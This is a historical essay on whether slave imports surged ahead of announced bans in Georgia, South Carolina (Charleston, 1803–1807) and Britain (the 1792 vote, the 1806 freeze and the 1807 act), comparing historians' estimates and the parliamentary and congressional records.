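Even if planters had five years' warning, they had other reasons to buy. Cotton growing was expanding quickly, and after the Carolinas closed, slave ships could not legally sell anywhere else on the mainland. Georgia's enslaved population rose from 29,264 in 1790 to 59,699 in 1800. At the usual mainland rate of a quarter per decade, it would have reached only about 37,000. The other 23,000 people must have come from abroad or from other states, but we cannot tell from the census how many were bought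 because a ban was coming. The case for an anticipation surge before 1803 is weak even in Georgia, the most likely place to find one.

Historians also disagree about how well Georgia's ban worked. Cabot finds that imports fell sharply after 1798, while the encyclopedia reports that planters widely ignored the law and Du Bois calls it "miserably enforced". Both accounts could be true if smugglers took over part of the trade.

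### Congress and the carrying trade

Congress could not stop a state from importing slaves, but it could act against Americans who sold them abroad. The House of Representatives asserted this power in 1790, in response to petitions from Quakers and from an abolition society led by Benjamin Franklin. An act of 22 March 1794 made it illegal to fit out a ship in an American port to carry slaves to a foreign country. Offenders could lose the ship and have to pay $200 for each person carried. By Wood's account, after South Carolina closed to slave imports, about 90 percent of American slave ships were supplying the West Indies rather than the United States, so the act covered most of the American slave trade.

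The act did little to stop it. American involvement dropped at first but was higher than ever by 1797, and the number of voyages to Cuba under the American flag doubled between 1794 and 1800. In Rhode Island, customs officials put the *Lucy*, a ship forfeited by Charles D'Wolf, up for auction. His accomplices kidnapped the deputy sent to bid against him, and the family got its ship back.

A second act, of 10 May 1800, barred Americans from investing in foreign slave voyages or serving on the ships, and let the navy seize offenders. The navy soon captured three vessels, one off Cuba with 120 captives aboard, but President Jefferson's administration then cut the fleet. In February 1803 Congress also added federal penalties to the state bans, making any ship that brought black people into a state that excluded them liable to forfeiture.

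The voyages to Cuba help explain why slave imports into the United States were low. American merchants had ships, experience and captives to sell throughout the 1790s, but most took their captives elsewhere because the nearest ports were closed to the trade.

### Between 92,000 and 170,000 people

Estimates of how many captives arrived in the United States between 1783 and 1807 differ by almost a factor of two. In a 1969 survey of the whole Atlantic slave trade, the historian Philip Curtin estimated 92,000, or roughly 3,700 a year. In 2004, James McMillin raised the estimate to about 170,000, or roughly 6,800 a year.

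The gap exists mainly because McMillin found more voyages. Earlier scholars relied mostly on European records of slave ships, which are a poor guide to vessels that sailed from Rhode Island or Charleston. In *The Final Victims*, McMillin (2004) used public and private papers in America and traced ships into Charleston, Savannah and New Orleans. His count is the better estimate of the trade's size, though it cannot establish how many people smugglers landed. A Commonplace review of Leonardo Marques's history of American slavers gives a lower figure of about 100,000, but it covers only ships flying the American flag.

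Even McMillin's high estimate of 170,000 arrivals makes a long national rush unlikely. Some 67,000 of them landed in South Carolina in the last four years before the ban, after the state reopened its port. If everyone else had arrived by 1803, the average for 1783 to 1803 would still be under 5,000 a year, including Charleston's busy years before 1787.

Smuggling could have hidden a larger trade. In 1804 a South Carolina congressman told the House that in the previous year or two Africans had entered his state in numbers "little short" of what a legal trade would have brought. Samuel Mitchell of New York cited a figure of 20,000 smuggled into Georgia and South Carolina in twelve months. The South Carolinian was explaining why his state had given up its ban, so he had a reason to describe the ban as useless. Mitchell's figure is about three times McMillin's yearly average and is hard to believe.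 Smuggling was clearly common, but these speeches are poor evidence of its scale.

### Why most of the twenty years passed without a rush

Planters had little reason to buy early, partly because the possible ban was so far off. A planter who bought a man in 1790 only because Congress might ban imports in 1808 would have borne the cost for eighteen years, by which time the man might be dead or past heavy work. It made more sense to wait, particularly for those who agreed with Barnwell that the ban would never come. Planters in Virginia and Maryland had no need to import slaves, since raising them there was cheaper, as Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut had told the Convention.

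Although a federal ban was distant and uncertain, people still wanted to buy captives, so the southern legislatures closed their ports. Planters short of workers gained from imports, but creditors worried about unpaid debts, and slaveholders with people to sell did better when captives were scarce. After 1791 many white southerners also feared that new arrivals would bring rebellion. For a time, opponents of imports prevailed in every importing state. The American states prohibited imports for much of the period before 1808, whereas the Danish government had lent planters money to buy captives during its own grace period.

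This restraint depended on each state legislature continuing to agree. Georgia had written its ban into its constitution, which made it hard to remove, but South Carolina's was an ordinary law that needed renewing every few years. South Carolina repealed it in December 1803, four years before a federal ban could take effect.

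## South Carolina: the port of Charleston reopened, 1803-1807

South Carolina's legislature voted on 17 December 1803 to let slave ships back into Charleston immediately. The state had kept them out for nearly seventeen years. Until the end of 1807, it was the only state where merchants could legally land captives from Africa. Slave traders knew that Congress could end the trade on 1 January 1808.

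Charleston's merchants hurried to import captives before the federal ban took effect on January 1, 1808, and some left written evidence of their haste. Unlike the Danish state on St. Croix, no government lent planters money to buy captives. But cotton was spreading inland in the same years, and the port had been closed too long for any recent year of legal trade to serve as a baseline.

### Why the legislature repealed its ban

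Cotton growing first created the pressure to reopen the port. In the 1790s the cotton gin, which separates the fibre from the seeds, made cotton profitable on farms far from the coast. The population of the South Carolina backcountry rose from about 111,000 in 1790 to 167,000 in 1800, while that of the coastal lowcountry hardly changed, according to Benjamin Concannon Smith's *The Black Vomit in Charleston*. Backcountry settlers wanted enslaved workers, and they bought some secretly from Georgia until that state closed its ports to the slave trade in 1798.

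Before 1801 so few legislators favoured reopening the trade that the assembly did not record how each member voted. By 1802 backcountry members thought they had enough votes to try. William Smith, a lawyer from the backcountry district of York, was the chief sponsor of the bill that passed in 1803.

Smugglers had also weakened the ban. Nobody knows how many Africans they landed, but legislators who had voted for the ban because they feared new arrivals could see that some were still coming.

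With 1808 approaching, legislators who wanted to import more Africans had to reopen the port soon or lose the chance. James McMillin, the historian who produced the highest estimate of American slave imports, told the Charleston City Paper that by 1803 it was evident that the federal government would ban the trade as soon as it could. The repeal itself may therefore have been an early effect of the deadline. However, the deadline cannot explain why the legislature acted in 1803, because legislators had known the date since 1787 and had renewed their ban several times as it drew nearer.

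The Louisiana Purchase explains the timing better. In the spring of 1803 the United States bought France's territory west of the Mississippi, along with New Orleans and the plantations around it. Nic Butler (2018), in *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, adds that the country had opened millions of acres of potential cotton land in 1798, when it organised the Mississippi Territory. Charleston was well placed to supply both regions with enslaved workers. By the mid-1790s it was the only American port with a direct shipping link to New Orleans. South Carolina's legislature reopened the slave trade less than two weeks after passing a resolution celebrating the purchase.

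### How much Louisiana mattered

Shugerman (2002), in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade*, argues that the purchase led the state to repeal its ban on slave imports. The repeal is puzzling because many lowcountry planters stood to lose by it. They already held many enslaved people, whose market value would fall as more captives arrived, and the price of rice, their main crop, was slipping. Shugerman argues that the state's politicians sacrificed their immediate financial and electoral interests for more distant benefits to the South. They wanted to "lay the foundations for a stable, thriving slave system in the west", which would extend southern political power.

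The evidence for this is mostly timing. Concannon Smith finds the argument convincing but concedes that nothing proves it directly. Some lowcountry men also had more to gain from the repeal than the price of their slaves would suggest. David Ramsay, for example, the Charleston physician who had assured voters in 1788 that planters need not fear the 1808 clause, had put his wife's entire inheritance of $25,000 into a canal linking the backcountry to Charleston. He also inherited seven thousand acres in Georgia's cotton country.

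Ramsay led the Medical Society of South Carolina, which advised in August 1802 that ships suspected of carrying yellow fever did not need quarantine. Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Savannah were tightening their quarantine rules at the time. Concannon Smith suspects that the society was trying to make it easier for slave ships to enter the port, but he has no document showing this.

Kenneth Morgan (2025), in *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*, also connects the reopening to Louisiana, but he puts more weight on commerce and political disagreement. In Morgan's account, the Louisiana Purchase promised new demand, which Charleston could meet by sending Africans on to New Orleans and Natchez. Politicians disagreed over whether this was desirable and fought bitterly over the trade from 1803 to 1806. Cabot attributes the repeal to planters who wanted workers for their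 new cotton fields and merchants who hoped to sell to Louisiana.

These accounts overlap a good deal. The Louisiana Purchase best explains why the vote came in 1803, while the growth of cotton explains why reopening the trade had supporters before anyone knew that France would sell. Shugerman's claim of a deliberate sacrifice for the South is harder to establish, since a legislator with land or debtors in the backcountry could have cast the same vote out of self-interest.

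Legislators were also gambling on what Congress would do about Louisiana, where it could restrict slave imports before 1808. In 1798 Congress had barred slaves from abroad from the Mississippi Territory but let settlers bring them from other states. If it applied the same rule to Louisiana, a state with an open port would have a great advantage.

### Arrivals year by year

On 1 January 1808 the *Charleston Courier* printed a short notice that the importation of slaves from Africa had ended that day, and gave the number landed in each year since the port reopened. The Charleston City Paper reproduces the figures:

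| Year | People landed | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 5,386 | |
| 1805 | 6,790 | up 26 percent |
| 1806 | 11,458 | up 69 percent |
| 1807 | 15,676 | up 37 percent |
| Total | 39,310 | |

The customs figures that William Smith, by then a United States senator, presented to the Senate in 1820 also came to about 39,000.

Later counts are higher. Butler uses the database of slaving voyages to estimate that up to 45,000 people arrived in about 270 voyages. According to Cabot, McMillin counts 67,000 for South Carolina, nearly 33,000 of them in 1807. Concannon Smith gives about 75,000 but no yearly breakdown. These last two totals may come from the same research, because Concannon Smith describes his as nearly a fifth of all the slaves ever brought to North America, and Cabot describes McMillin's in almost the same way.

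The counts differ mainly in how many ships the historians found. The voyage database lists 270 voyages, with an average of about 167 people each. The Charleston City Paper, which relies heavily on McMillin, mentions more than 400 ships. McMillin's total of 67,000 people divided among 400 ships is about 168 each, nearly the same average. The *Courier* may also have counted only people brought straight from Africa, leaving out any who came through the Caribbean. Its figures are best read as a minimum, and McMillin's total is probably closer to the truth.

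The final rush also looks sharper in McMillin's count than in the *Courier*'s. Imports in 1807 were almost three times the average of the previous three years in McMillin's figures, and twice the average in the *Courier*'s.

*The Story of Gadsden's Wharf* (Butler 2018) reports that about 10,000 captives arrived in Charleston in the four years from 1783 to 1787, or some 2,500 a year. In 1804, the first year after the port reopened, 5,386 landed, more than double that annual average. The deadline was still three years away, so much of the demand probably came from cotton and from planters who had gone years without a legal supply.

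The growth in slave imports after 1804 more strongly suggests a rush to beat a deadline, but imports may also have grown gradually because merchants needed time to fit out ships and find buyers. The largest percentage increase came in 1806, before Congress had passed a ban. Traders who expected the ban would have begun to hurry by then, but a cotton boom could have produced the same pattern.

### Who owned the ships

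Merchants could respond quickly because American ships were already carrying slaves to Cuba and other foreign colonies. The repeal gave them a legal market in Charleston, where the federal penalties of February 1803 no longer applied.

Charleston's own merchants became major slave traders. They sponsored more than 90 voyages in 1806 and 1807, and one firm, Gardner and Phillips, fitted out at least 15 vessels for Africa in 1807. According to the Charleston City Paper, slave ships registered in Charleston did more business in those two years than those of any other port except Liverpool. Ebenezer Thomas, a Charleston bookseller, remembered that buyers took the cargoes "with avidity" as fast as the ships came back.

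Rhode Islanders also joined in. Cabot writes that news of the Louisiana Purchase had set off a speculative frenzy among the state's slave traders. Newport's slave traffic peaked in 1807, twenty years after Rhode Island outlawed the trade, according to Newport Middle Passage's *How important was Newport to the American slave trade?* British ships came too, including the brig *Duddon*, which arrived in February 1806 with 173 people for the Charleston firm of Gibson and Broadfoot.

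About 200 slave voyages reached Charleston between late February 1806 and the end of 1807. The city's merchants sponsored more than 90 voyages over a slightly longer period, but some of those ships never came back, so outsiders probably owned at least half of the ships that arrived.

### Where the captives went

William Smith presented his records to the Senate in 1820 to show that Charleston's trade had supplied the western frontier rather than South Carolina. He had sponsored the repeal and was now arguing for the unrestricted expansion of slavery, so he had reason to stress the benefit to the West. Butler partly agrees, writing that almost all the new arrivals had moved westward by the end of 1808. Cabot finds that Carolina cotton planters bought the large majority, and that merchants sent a smaller number on by sea to New Orleans or overland to Georgia. Part of the disagreement may be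 over the meaning of "westward", since the Carolina backcountry also lies west of Charleston.

Records of the coastal traffic support Cabot. Ships from Charleston carried about 2,000 people to the Territory of Orleans, the southern part of the Louisiana Purchase, in the four years before the federal ban. They were close to 30 percent of all the slaves brought into the territory, so the total was about 7,000. Even if all of them had come from Charleston, they would have made up less than a fifth of the *Courier*'s total. Shipping records would not include people whom traders marched overland, but that traffic would have to have been enormous for William Smith to be right.

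This counts against the idea that Louisiana drove the repeal but does not rule it out. Legislators could have hoped for a larger western market than Charleston's merchants found, and Congress kept that market closed at first. In March 1804 it barred both foreign slaves and the domestic slave trade from the new territory, effective that October. Louisiana's planters were furious and suspected that Congress meant to make South Carolina "the Sole importer for Louisiana".

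A year later Congress relented, partly because it feared that the territory's discontented planters might break away. The act of March 1805 let people bring slaves into the territory from anywhere in the United States but kept the ban on direct imports from abroad. Charleston merchants could now bring Africans into port legally and ship them to New Orleans as domestic goods. Often the captives never set foot in Charleston. A captain bound for New Orleans would anchor beside a newly arrived slave ship, buy the people he wanted for less than the market price, and sail on with them.

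On 9 March 1807, James Gordon of Charleston sent a "New negro man with a collar" to New Orleans, according to a shipping manifest transcribed in AfriGeneas' *Inward Slave Manifests for the Port of New Orleans*. Traders used "new negro" for a person recently brought from Africa.

### Attempts to tax or close the trade

Soon after the repeal, David Bard of Pennsylvania proposed that Congress use its power to tax slave imports at the maximum of ten dollars for each person landed. He told the House that slavery itself, as well as the trade, was "radically unjust", and asked what foreigners would think of a republic that denounced tyranny while holding a million people as slaves. In the debate, according to *Chained to History*, "not a single voice was raised in defense" of South Carolina's decision.

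The tax still failed. Southern opponents presented it as a federal attack on one state for doing what it had every right to do, and that argument won over members of Congress from the Upper South and New England. Several more proposals to tax or limit the trade failed over the next year and a half.

The tax probably wouldn't have kept many ships away. The Charleston City Paper reports that local businesses shipped out $18 million in goods to exchange for captives, or about $270 per person using McMillin's figure of 67,000 people. A ten-dollar tax would have added less than 4 percent to that cost, which excludes ships and crews. The tax would have served opponents of the trade mainly by putting the government's disapproval on record.

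Two members of Congress also tried to have the federal ban announced earlier. In December 1805 Senator Stephen Bradley of Vermont introduced a bill to prohibit imports from 1808, but the Senate postponed it for a year. In February 1806 Barnabas Bidwell of Massachusetts tried to add a ban, effective after 31 December 1807, to a slave-tax bill in the House, but the House rejected his amendment by 86 votes to 17. Either measure would have given traders about two years' formal notice. Even without that notice, anyone who followed the debates knew that members of both houses had drafted a ban.

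Opponents within South Carolina also tried to close the port again. Morgan describes continuing disputes over the trade, which the state legislature was still debating in late 1806 and 1807. William Smith, who became president of the state senate in 1806, fought to keep the port open until the federal ban, and his side won each time. Although the legislature had repeatedly renewed its earlier ban, it refused to close the port again when only a few years of legal trade remained.

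### The federal act of 2 March 1807

President Jefferson asked Congress for a ban in his annual message of 2 December 1806. He said no law could take effect before 1808, but acting early would help to "prevent, by timely notice, expeditions which cannot be completed before that day". He was thinking of ships that would set out too late to return before the deadline, but the same notice gave merchants who could still return in time a reason to sail at once.

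Few members of Congress defended the trade, and most of the debate was about how to enforce a ban. The hardest question was what to do with people whom smugglers landed after 1807. Many northerners wanted to free them, arguing that a government that sold them would be completing the smuggler's crime. Southerners replied that nobody in a slave state would report a smuggler if doing so meant more free black people in the neighbourhood.

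The House split 60 to 60 on a proposal that no person should be sold as a slave under the act. The Speaker, Nathaniel Macon of North Carolina, broke the tie by voting against it. The final law denied smugglers and their buyers any title to the captives but let each state decide what to do with them, so a state could still sell them.

The House passed the bill by 113 votes to 5, and Jefferson signed it on 2 March 1807. Anyone who fitted out a slave ship faced a fine of $20,000 and the loss of the vessel. Importing and selling captives carried five to ten years in prison, and anyone who knowingly bought a captive could be fined $800. Ships of forty tons or more could still carry slaves along the coast for sale. Morgan notes that Congress acted without much pressure from abolitionists.

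### Ten months to make a voyage

A merchant who began to fit out a ship when Jefferson signed the act had ten months before the ban took effect, which was long enough for a slaving voyage but left little room for delay. As a rough guide to the timing, one ship listed by SlaveVoyages left Rhode Island on 29 December 1806, bought captives on the Windward Coast of West Africa and sold them in Charleston during 1807.

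As late as mid-1807, a Charleston merchant sent the order "Get as many slaves as you can". The Charleston City Paper reports that more than 12,000 people arrived in the last three months of that year. This figure is hard to reconcile with the *Courier*'s total of 15,676 for all of 1807 and fits better with McMillin's 33,000. On his count, more than a third of the year's captives landed in those three months.

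So many ships reached the African coast that their captains struggled to fill them. Some came back half full, and others brought old or sick people whom nobody in Charleston wanted to buy. A fire destroyed one Charleston ship on the coast in June, and an explosion destroyed another at Loango Bay. In November a captain reported seeing the brig *Nancy* at the Îles de Los, off what is now Guinea, with 94 captives on board and the entire crew dead.

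Butler's totals give an average of roughly 210 people per ship before late February 1806 and about 150 afterwards. For the last part of the rush, this conflicts with his statement that traders packed more people into each ship in these four years than ever before. Some of the later vessels may have been smaller, and people could be terribly crowded on a small ship. The averages also depend partly on estimates for ships with no surviving headcount. Still, the rush to Charleston, like the Danish expansion of the 1790s, seems to have come from more ships rather than fuller ones.

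Slave ships had been landing people at about a dozen wharves in Charleston. On 17 February 1806 the city council ordered them all to use Gadsden's Wharf, at the northern edge of the city, because the growing traffic was making the waterfront congested and dangerous. The council acted only a week after General Gadsden's widow died in the family's house near the wharf, so Butler suspects that the owners had previously refused to have slave ships so close to it. Between the order and the end of 1807, by Butler's figures, about 30,000 people passed through the wharf.

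Late in 1807, Charleston's "Merchants and Planters" asked the United States Senate to change the law because "their said Vessels and Cargoes might arrive subsequent to the 1st day of January". UNCG's *Petition #11380708* summarises their appeal, in which they said they were in a "distressful and unfortunate predicament". They had known the date for at least several months, and many for years, but had sent out ships with little time to spare. Customs officers could seize a ship that arrived late, but its captives would still be sold, because the act left the state to decide what happened to them.

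### People kept back for a higher price

Merchants could still sell captives after the deadline if the ship had arrived before it. Some kept people in the warehouses on Gadsden's Wharf, or on board ship, and waited for the end of imports to push prices up. Many of the captives died of fevers, exposure and frostbite. One observer put the deaths at about 700 in three months and described carpenters making coffins every day. If those were the months in which 12,000 people arrived, roughly one in seventeen died after surviving the crossing.

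Late in 1807 the *Courier* carried a notice calling a meeting of everyone with an interest in the slave trade, with no reason given. McMillin finds this suspicious and, based on the pattern of arrivals, thinks some merchants were holding captives off the market. They may have agreed to do so, though nobody has found a record of the meeting.

The decision to delay sales is some of the best evidence that traders were acting on the deadline. Feeding and guarding people for months was expensive, and each death was a loss to the owner. A merchant would accept those costs only if he expected the ban to hold well enough to raise prices. Many Danish planters, by contrast, had bet that their government would never enforce its ban. However, so many ships reached Charleston at the end of 1807 that some of the delay may have come from a shortage of buyers at prices merchants would accept.

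On 1 January 1808 the *Courier* was still advertising people from ships that had arrived before the ban took effect. Several thousand remained unsold until the middle of the year, and the last sales took place before the year ended. Charleston's shipping business slumped soon afterwards and did not recover for most of the period before the Civil War. McMillin thinks the end of the slave trade was one of several causes.

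## Britain: a date voted in 1792, and a freeze on new slave ships in 1806

In the summer of 1806, while Charleston's merchants were hurrying ships to Africa, the British Parliament passed a law to prevent a similar rush from British ports. After 1 August, merchants could send out only ships already in the slave trade, plus a few they had already contracted for. This was a standstill rule, which freezes an activity at its existing level until a full ban applies. The full ban took effect nine months later.

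British politicians had been arguing for fourteen years about how much time to give planters and traders before ending the slave trade. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end it in 1796, but the House of Lords never agreed, so the trade remained legal after that date.

### Choosing a date in 1792

More than 500 petitions against the slave trade reached Parliament in 1792. On 2 April William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, moved to abolish the trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually". At about six the next morning, members accepted his amendment by 193 votes to 125 and passed the amended motion, which set no date for abolition, by 230 to 85.

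On 5 April the London Abolition Committee warned that the interval before abolition offered "a prospect of redoubled Cruelties and Ravages on the Coast of Africa". Mullen (2021) quotes the warning in *Henry Dundas*, a study of the minister's part in the delay.

Dundas presented his plan on 23 April. The trade to British colonies would end on 1 January 1800, and several of his twelve resolutions would have limited it in the meantime. Ships not already in the trade would be barred from it after 1 May 1792, as they later were under the 1806 freeze. From May 1793 British ships would stop supplying foreign colonies, which had taken almost half of the captives the year before. From 1797 importers would pay a duty on each person landed.

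Other parts of the plan encouraged planters to buy people who could have children. Ships could carry no more men than women, no men over twenty and no women over sixteen. Like the Danish commissioners a few months earlier, Dundas expected births to eventually replace imports. Charles James Fox, a leading opposition member, replied that slave traders would now have permission to steal only innocent children.

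Dundas justified the eight years by pointing out that Jamaica and some smaller islands kept almost all the captives they imported, which he took as proof that they still needed them. Lord Mornington answered that planters were using these people to clear new land, so the existing estates could manage without more. He and others then proposed earlier dates:

| End date proposed | Votes for it | Votes for keeping 1800 |
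|---|---|---|
| 1793 | 109 | 158 |
| 1795 | 121 | 161 |
| 1796 | 151 | 132 |

Dundas withdrew from the proceedings after the Commons chose 1796. He had probably discussed his own preferred date with the planters' side. *Clarifying Henry Dundas' role as a 'great delayer'* (Mullen, 2021) describes private talks in early April between Dundas and London's West India merchants, one of whom called the talks a "means of escaping our entire destruction". The bishop of London recorded Dundas's view that the planters and merchants would have accepted 1800.

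The historian David Brion Davis reasoned that the earlier date gave planters less time to stock their estates. Dundas made a similar point in 1795 to argue for a grace period, telling the Commons that planters needed time to import enough people to secure their future workforce.

In the Lords, opponents insisted on hearing evidence for themselves. They examined seven witnesses, and on 5 June 1792 the House postponed the rest until the next session. In February 1793 the Commons voted 61 to 53 against taking the matter up again.

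Historians still argue about how much of this was Dundas's fault. Mullen calls him a "great delayer", while Tom Devine thinks abolition in the 1790s was close to impossible whatever Dundas did. Wilberforce himself believed that no bill would have passed the Lords in 1792. But traders and planters had to act on what they expected at the time. On 2 May 1792 Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, concluded that the planters' side "had no chance" of preventing abolition. From April 1792 to February 1793, a Jamaican planter had good reason to believe that imports would end within a few years.

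### Did the vote set off a surge?

The timing of Jamaica's record imports in 1793 fits a response to the vote. A slaving voyage could take a year to reach the Caribbean. One ship listed by SlaveVoyages left England on 28 August 1792 and landed its captives in Jamaica on 24 August 1793. Merchants who fitted out ships after hearing of the vote would have added mostly to the 1793 total.

However, the high sugar and coffee prices that followed the revolt in Saint-Domingue could have produced the same pattern, even if planters ignored Parliament.

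The change in whom planters preferred to buy is better evidence that they were preparing for a ban. In 1788 the Jamaican assembly, worried that Parliament might abolish the trade, concluded that the island had too few women to sustain its enslaved population. Mullen cites research by Colleen Vasconcellos showing that Jamaican planters afterwards came to prefer women of childbearing age to men. A planter who only wanted to profit from high sugar prices would have had less reason to stop preferring young men. But the change began before the 1792 vote, and it does not show that planters bought more people overall.

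The effect of the vote is even harder to isolate after 1793. France declared war on Britain that February, and a financial collapse the same year bankrupted several of Bristol's main slave traders. Others cut back their voyages, according to Discovering Bristol's *William Matthews*. Its companion page, *Changes in trade*, suggests that some merchants may have left because they expected abolition to succeed. This is plausible, since an expected ban can make merchants reluctant to invest in new ships even as planters hurry to buy enslaved workers. Imports surge before a ban only if enough merchants expect to recover their costs before the deadline.

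Totals for longer periods show that the trade was larger after 1792, but not when it began to grow. Eltis (2001) estimates that British ships took 924,500 captives from Africa between 1780 and 1807. Mullen gives more than 583,000 for voyages from 1793 onwards, or roughly 39,000 a year, which leaves about 26,000 a year for 1780 to 1792. This comparison probably exaggerates the increase, because the American war depressed the trade until 1783 and the two totals come from different versions of the voyage data.

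The British slave trade overall showed little sign of accelerating as abolition came closer. British ships carried nearly 400,000 captives in about 1,340 voyages from 1791 to 1800, or about 40,000 a year, and another 266,000 from 1801 to 1807, or about 38,000 a year. In Charleston, by contrast, arrivals rose every year until the port closed.

By then, British traders had seen several attempts at abolition fail. In 1796 the Commons voted 74 to 70 against a bill to end the trade the following March. It rejected further bills by similar margins in 1798 and 1799, passed one in 1804 that the Lords postponed, and narrowly rejected another in 1805. A merchant who rushed to ship more slaves each time abolition looked close would have been wrong every time, so unsurprisingly the trade stayed fairly steady.

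Between 1795 and 1808 the British army also bought about 13,400 enslaved men for its West India regiments. That was almost 4 percent of the 366,357 people whom British ships carried to the British Caribbean in those years. The historian Roger Buckley, whose work Mullen cites, describes the government as the largest single buyer. Its demand came from the war with France and would have added to imports with or without a deadline.

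### Ending the foreign trade first

The prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806. Lord Grenville and Fox, who both wanted abolition, led the new government. They began with the part of the trade that British planters had the least interest in defending.

Parliament passed the first act on 23 May 1806. It banned British merchants from supplying captives to foreign colonies, restricted imports into territories that Britain had captured during the war, and stopped foreign slave ships from fitting out in British ports. Many planters liked the ban on supplying foreign colonies because captives sold there would grow sugar that competed with their own. Sir William Young, a planter who had long opposed abolition, called the bill a boon to the West India merchants, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Isaac Gascoyne, a member for Liverpool, thought the bill was a scheme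 to abolish the slave trade indirectly.

Gascoyne had a point. The Duke of Clarence, a son of the King and a firm defender of the trade, told the Lords that merchants re-exported more than 22,000 of some 38,000 captives from the British islands to foreign colonies. He called this nearly two-thirds of the trade, though his numbers come to 58 percent. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* puts the share of the trade that the act destroyed at two-thirds to three-quarters.

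Clarence also warned that Americans would take over the business. According to Hansard, Grenville replied that the British navy controlled the Atlantic and that every American state except Carolina was more or less against the trade. He underestimated Carolina, where slave imports into Charleston rose to their peak the following year. There is no evidence that the British act caused the increase, but it left American traders with less competition on the African coast.

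The act also made a rush to the British colonies easier, because ships that had supplied Cuba or the Spanish mainland now needed another market. The British islands were the only large one still legal for British ships.

### A promise without a date

Fox announced on 3 June 1806 that he would propose a resolution on abolition the following week. He explained that it was too late in the session for a bill, according to Hansard. On 10 June he asked the Commons to declare the trade contrary to "justice, humanity, and sound policy" and to promise to abolish it "with all practicable expedition". Hansard's *Commons Chamber* shows that he deliberately left the date and method open, though he said he favoured immediate abolition.

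The Commons agreed by 114 votes to 15. The Lords followed on 24 June by 41 to 20, and Hansard again records no commitment to a date. Traders now knew that both Houses meant to abolish the trade and that they could keep trading until at least the next session.

During the Commons debate, Lord Castlereagh, who wanted a rising import duty instead, called such resolutions "the Slave-merchants' harvests" and predicted that traders would seek more captives than usual before a ban took effect. Wilberforce thought Castlereagh's duties would only prolong the trade. But the ministers evidently took the danger seriously, because within weeks they had a bill before Parliament to prevent new ships from joining the trade.

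### How the freeze worked

The King approved the act on 21 July 1806. It applied to ships leaving any port in Great Britain to collect captives in Africa, according to the text reproduced in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*. From 1 August, customs officers could let such a ship leave in only two main cases. Either its current owners had already used it in the slave trade before that date, or they had contracted for it for that purpose before 10 June.

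The second date was the day Fox proposed his resolution, so a merchant who ordered a ship because he had read about the debate was too late. Fox had given a week's notice, and someone who moved very quickly could still have signed a contract in time. But because the cut-off date came before the act was passed, it prevented most of the rush to order ships that a future date would have encouraged.

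The act was less strict about ships that merchants already owned. By its wording, an owner could keep a ship in the slave trade if he had employed it there before 1 August, even if he had first done so in late June or July. Once the bill became law, he had only eleven days left to do this.

Owners had to prove that their ships qualified. A customs officer could require the captain or an owner to swear to this, and had to attach a certificate to the ship's clearance. For a ship under contract, the owners had until 1 August to give sworn evidence to commissioners appointed by the Treasury, and false evidence counted as perjury. The owners of a ship that carried captives without the proper papers had to pay £50 for each person.

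Parliament made one further exception, for merchants who had lost ships to the enemy or to age and damage since 1 January 1806. If they had goods or unpaid debts on the African coast, the Treasury could license replacement ships to collect them, "either by the Purchase of Slaves or otherwise". The new ships could not exceed the tonnage of the old ones, and merchants had to apply before 1 August. They could not get a licence to replace a ship lost after that date, so the fleet could hardly grow and could shrink as ships wore out or were lost in the war.

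The freeze was to last for two years after the end of the parliamentary session. The session ended on 23 July 1806, according to Hansard, so the act would have expired in July 1808. The government had until then to pass a full ban, or new ships could again enter the trade.

Limiting the number of ships also limited the number of voyages, because an owner could not easily send the same vessel twice before the trade closed. One ship listed in SlaveVoyages left England on 8 December 1806, landed its captives in Jamaica on 20 July 1807 and returned home on 21 November, almost a year after it set out. Owners could still try to fill their ships more quickly or pack more people aboard, within the limits of earlier laws on crowding, and the act did not restrict how many captives a planter could buy.

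The larger weakness was that Parliament froze the fleet at a size suited to a much bigger market. Ships that had supplied foreign colonies qualified because they were already in the trade. On Clarence's figures, the fleet had delivered 38,000 captives, but merchants could now sell only to colonies that had been keeping about 16,000. If every ship had kept sailing and found buyers, the British islands' retained imports could have more than doubled without any new ships. The freeze kept newcomers out, but only falling prices or a lack of credit would discourage the merchants already in the trade.

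### The Lords debate the freeze

Grenville defended the bill in the Lords on 15 July 1806. He said that because both Houses had decided to end the trade as soon as possible, they had to prevent the "superabundant supply of slaves" that merchants would otherwise try to bring into the West Indies in the meantime. His speech, recorded in Hansard, is unusually direct evidence that a government expected imports to surge before a ban and legislated to prevent it. He added that the bill would protect British merchants from entering a business certain to lose them money.

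Lord Westmoreland objected to the requirement that a ship keep the same owners. If one of several partners died or went bankrupt, he argued, ownership would change and the remaining partners could no longer use the ship in the trade. Lord Eldon agreed, and thought Parliament could protect those partners without weakening the rest of the bill.

Lord Ellenborough, a judge, replied that the wording did not have this effect and that the surviving partners could keep using the ship under its old registration. Lord Lauderdale defended the rule on different grounds, arguing that traders had received ample notice that Parliament meant to abolish the trade, and that letting new owners in would only increase the number who later demanded compensation.

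If Westmoreland read the bill correctly, the hardship he described was real. But without some restriction on ownership, merchants who wanted to leave the trade could have sold their places to others who wanted to make the most of its last months, and the number of ships would have stayed the same.

The Lords rejected Westmoreland's amendment to remove the ownership rule. They also refused to give merchants until 1 September to obtain licences or to let the freeze expire at the end of the next session.

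### Five weeks' notice in 1807

Grenville introduced the abolition bill in the Lords on 2 January 1807 and promised about two weeks' notice before the main debate, according to Hansard. The Commons approved the bill in principle on 23 February by 283 votes to 16. The King gave his assent on 25 March.

Under the act, no ship could clear out on a slaving voyage after 1 May 1807, and nobody could land captives in a British colony after 1 March 1808. Discovering Bristol gives the penalty as the loss of the ship and £100 for each captive, twice the amount under the 1806 freeze.

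Merchants therefore had only 37 days between the royal assent and the first deadline, or about four months if they started preparing when Grenville introduced his bill. The second deadline gave ships already on their way ten more months to finish their voyages. The American act set a single deadline for landing captives, so a Charleston merchant could keep sending out ships as long as he thought they might get back in time, whereas the British act would have made him stop in May.

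The earlier freeze mattered most in these four months. Once the bill was before Parliament, merchants had a strong reason to send every available ship to Africa, but the freeze barred them from adding ships from other trades.

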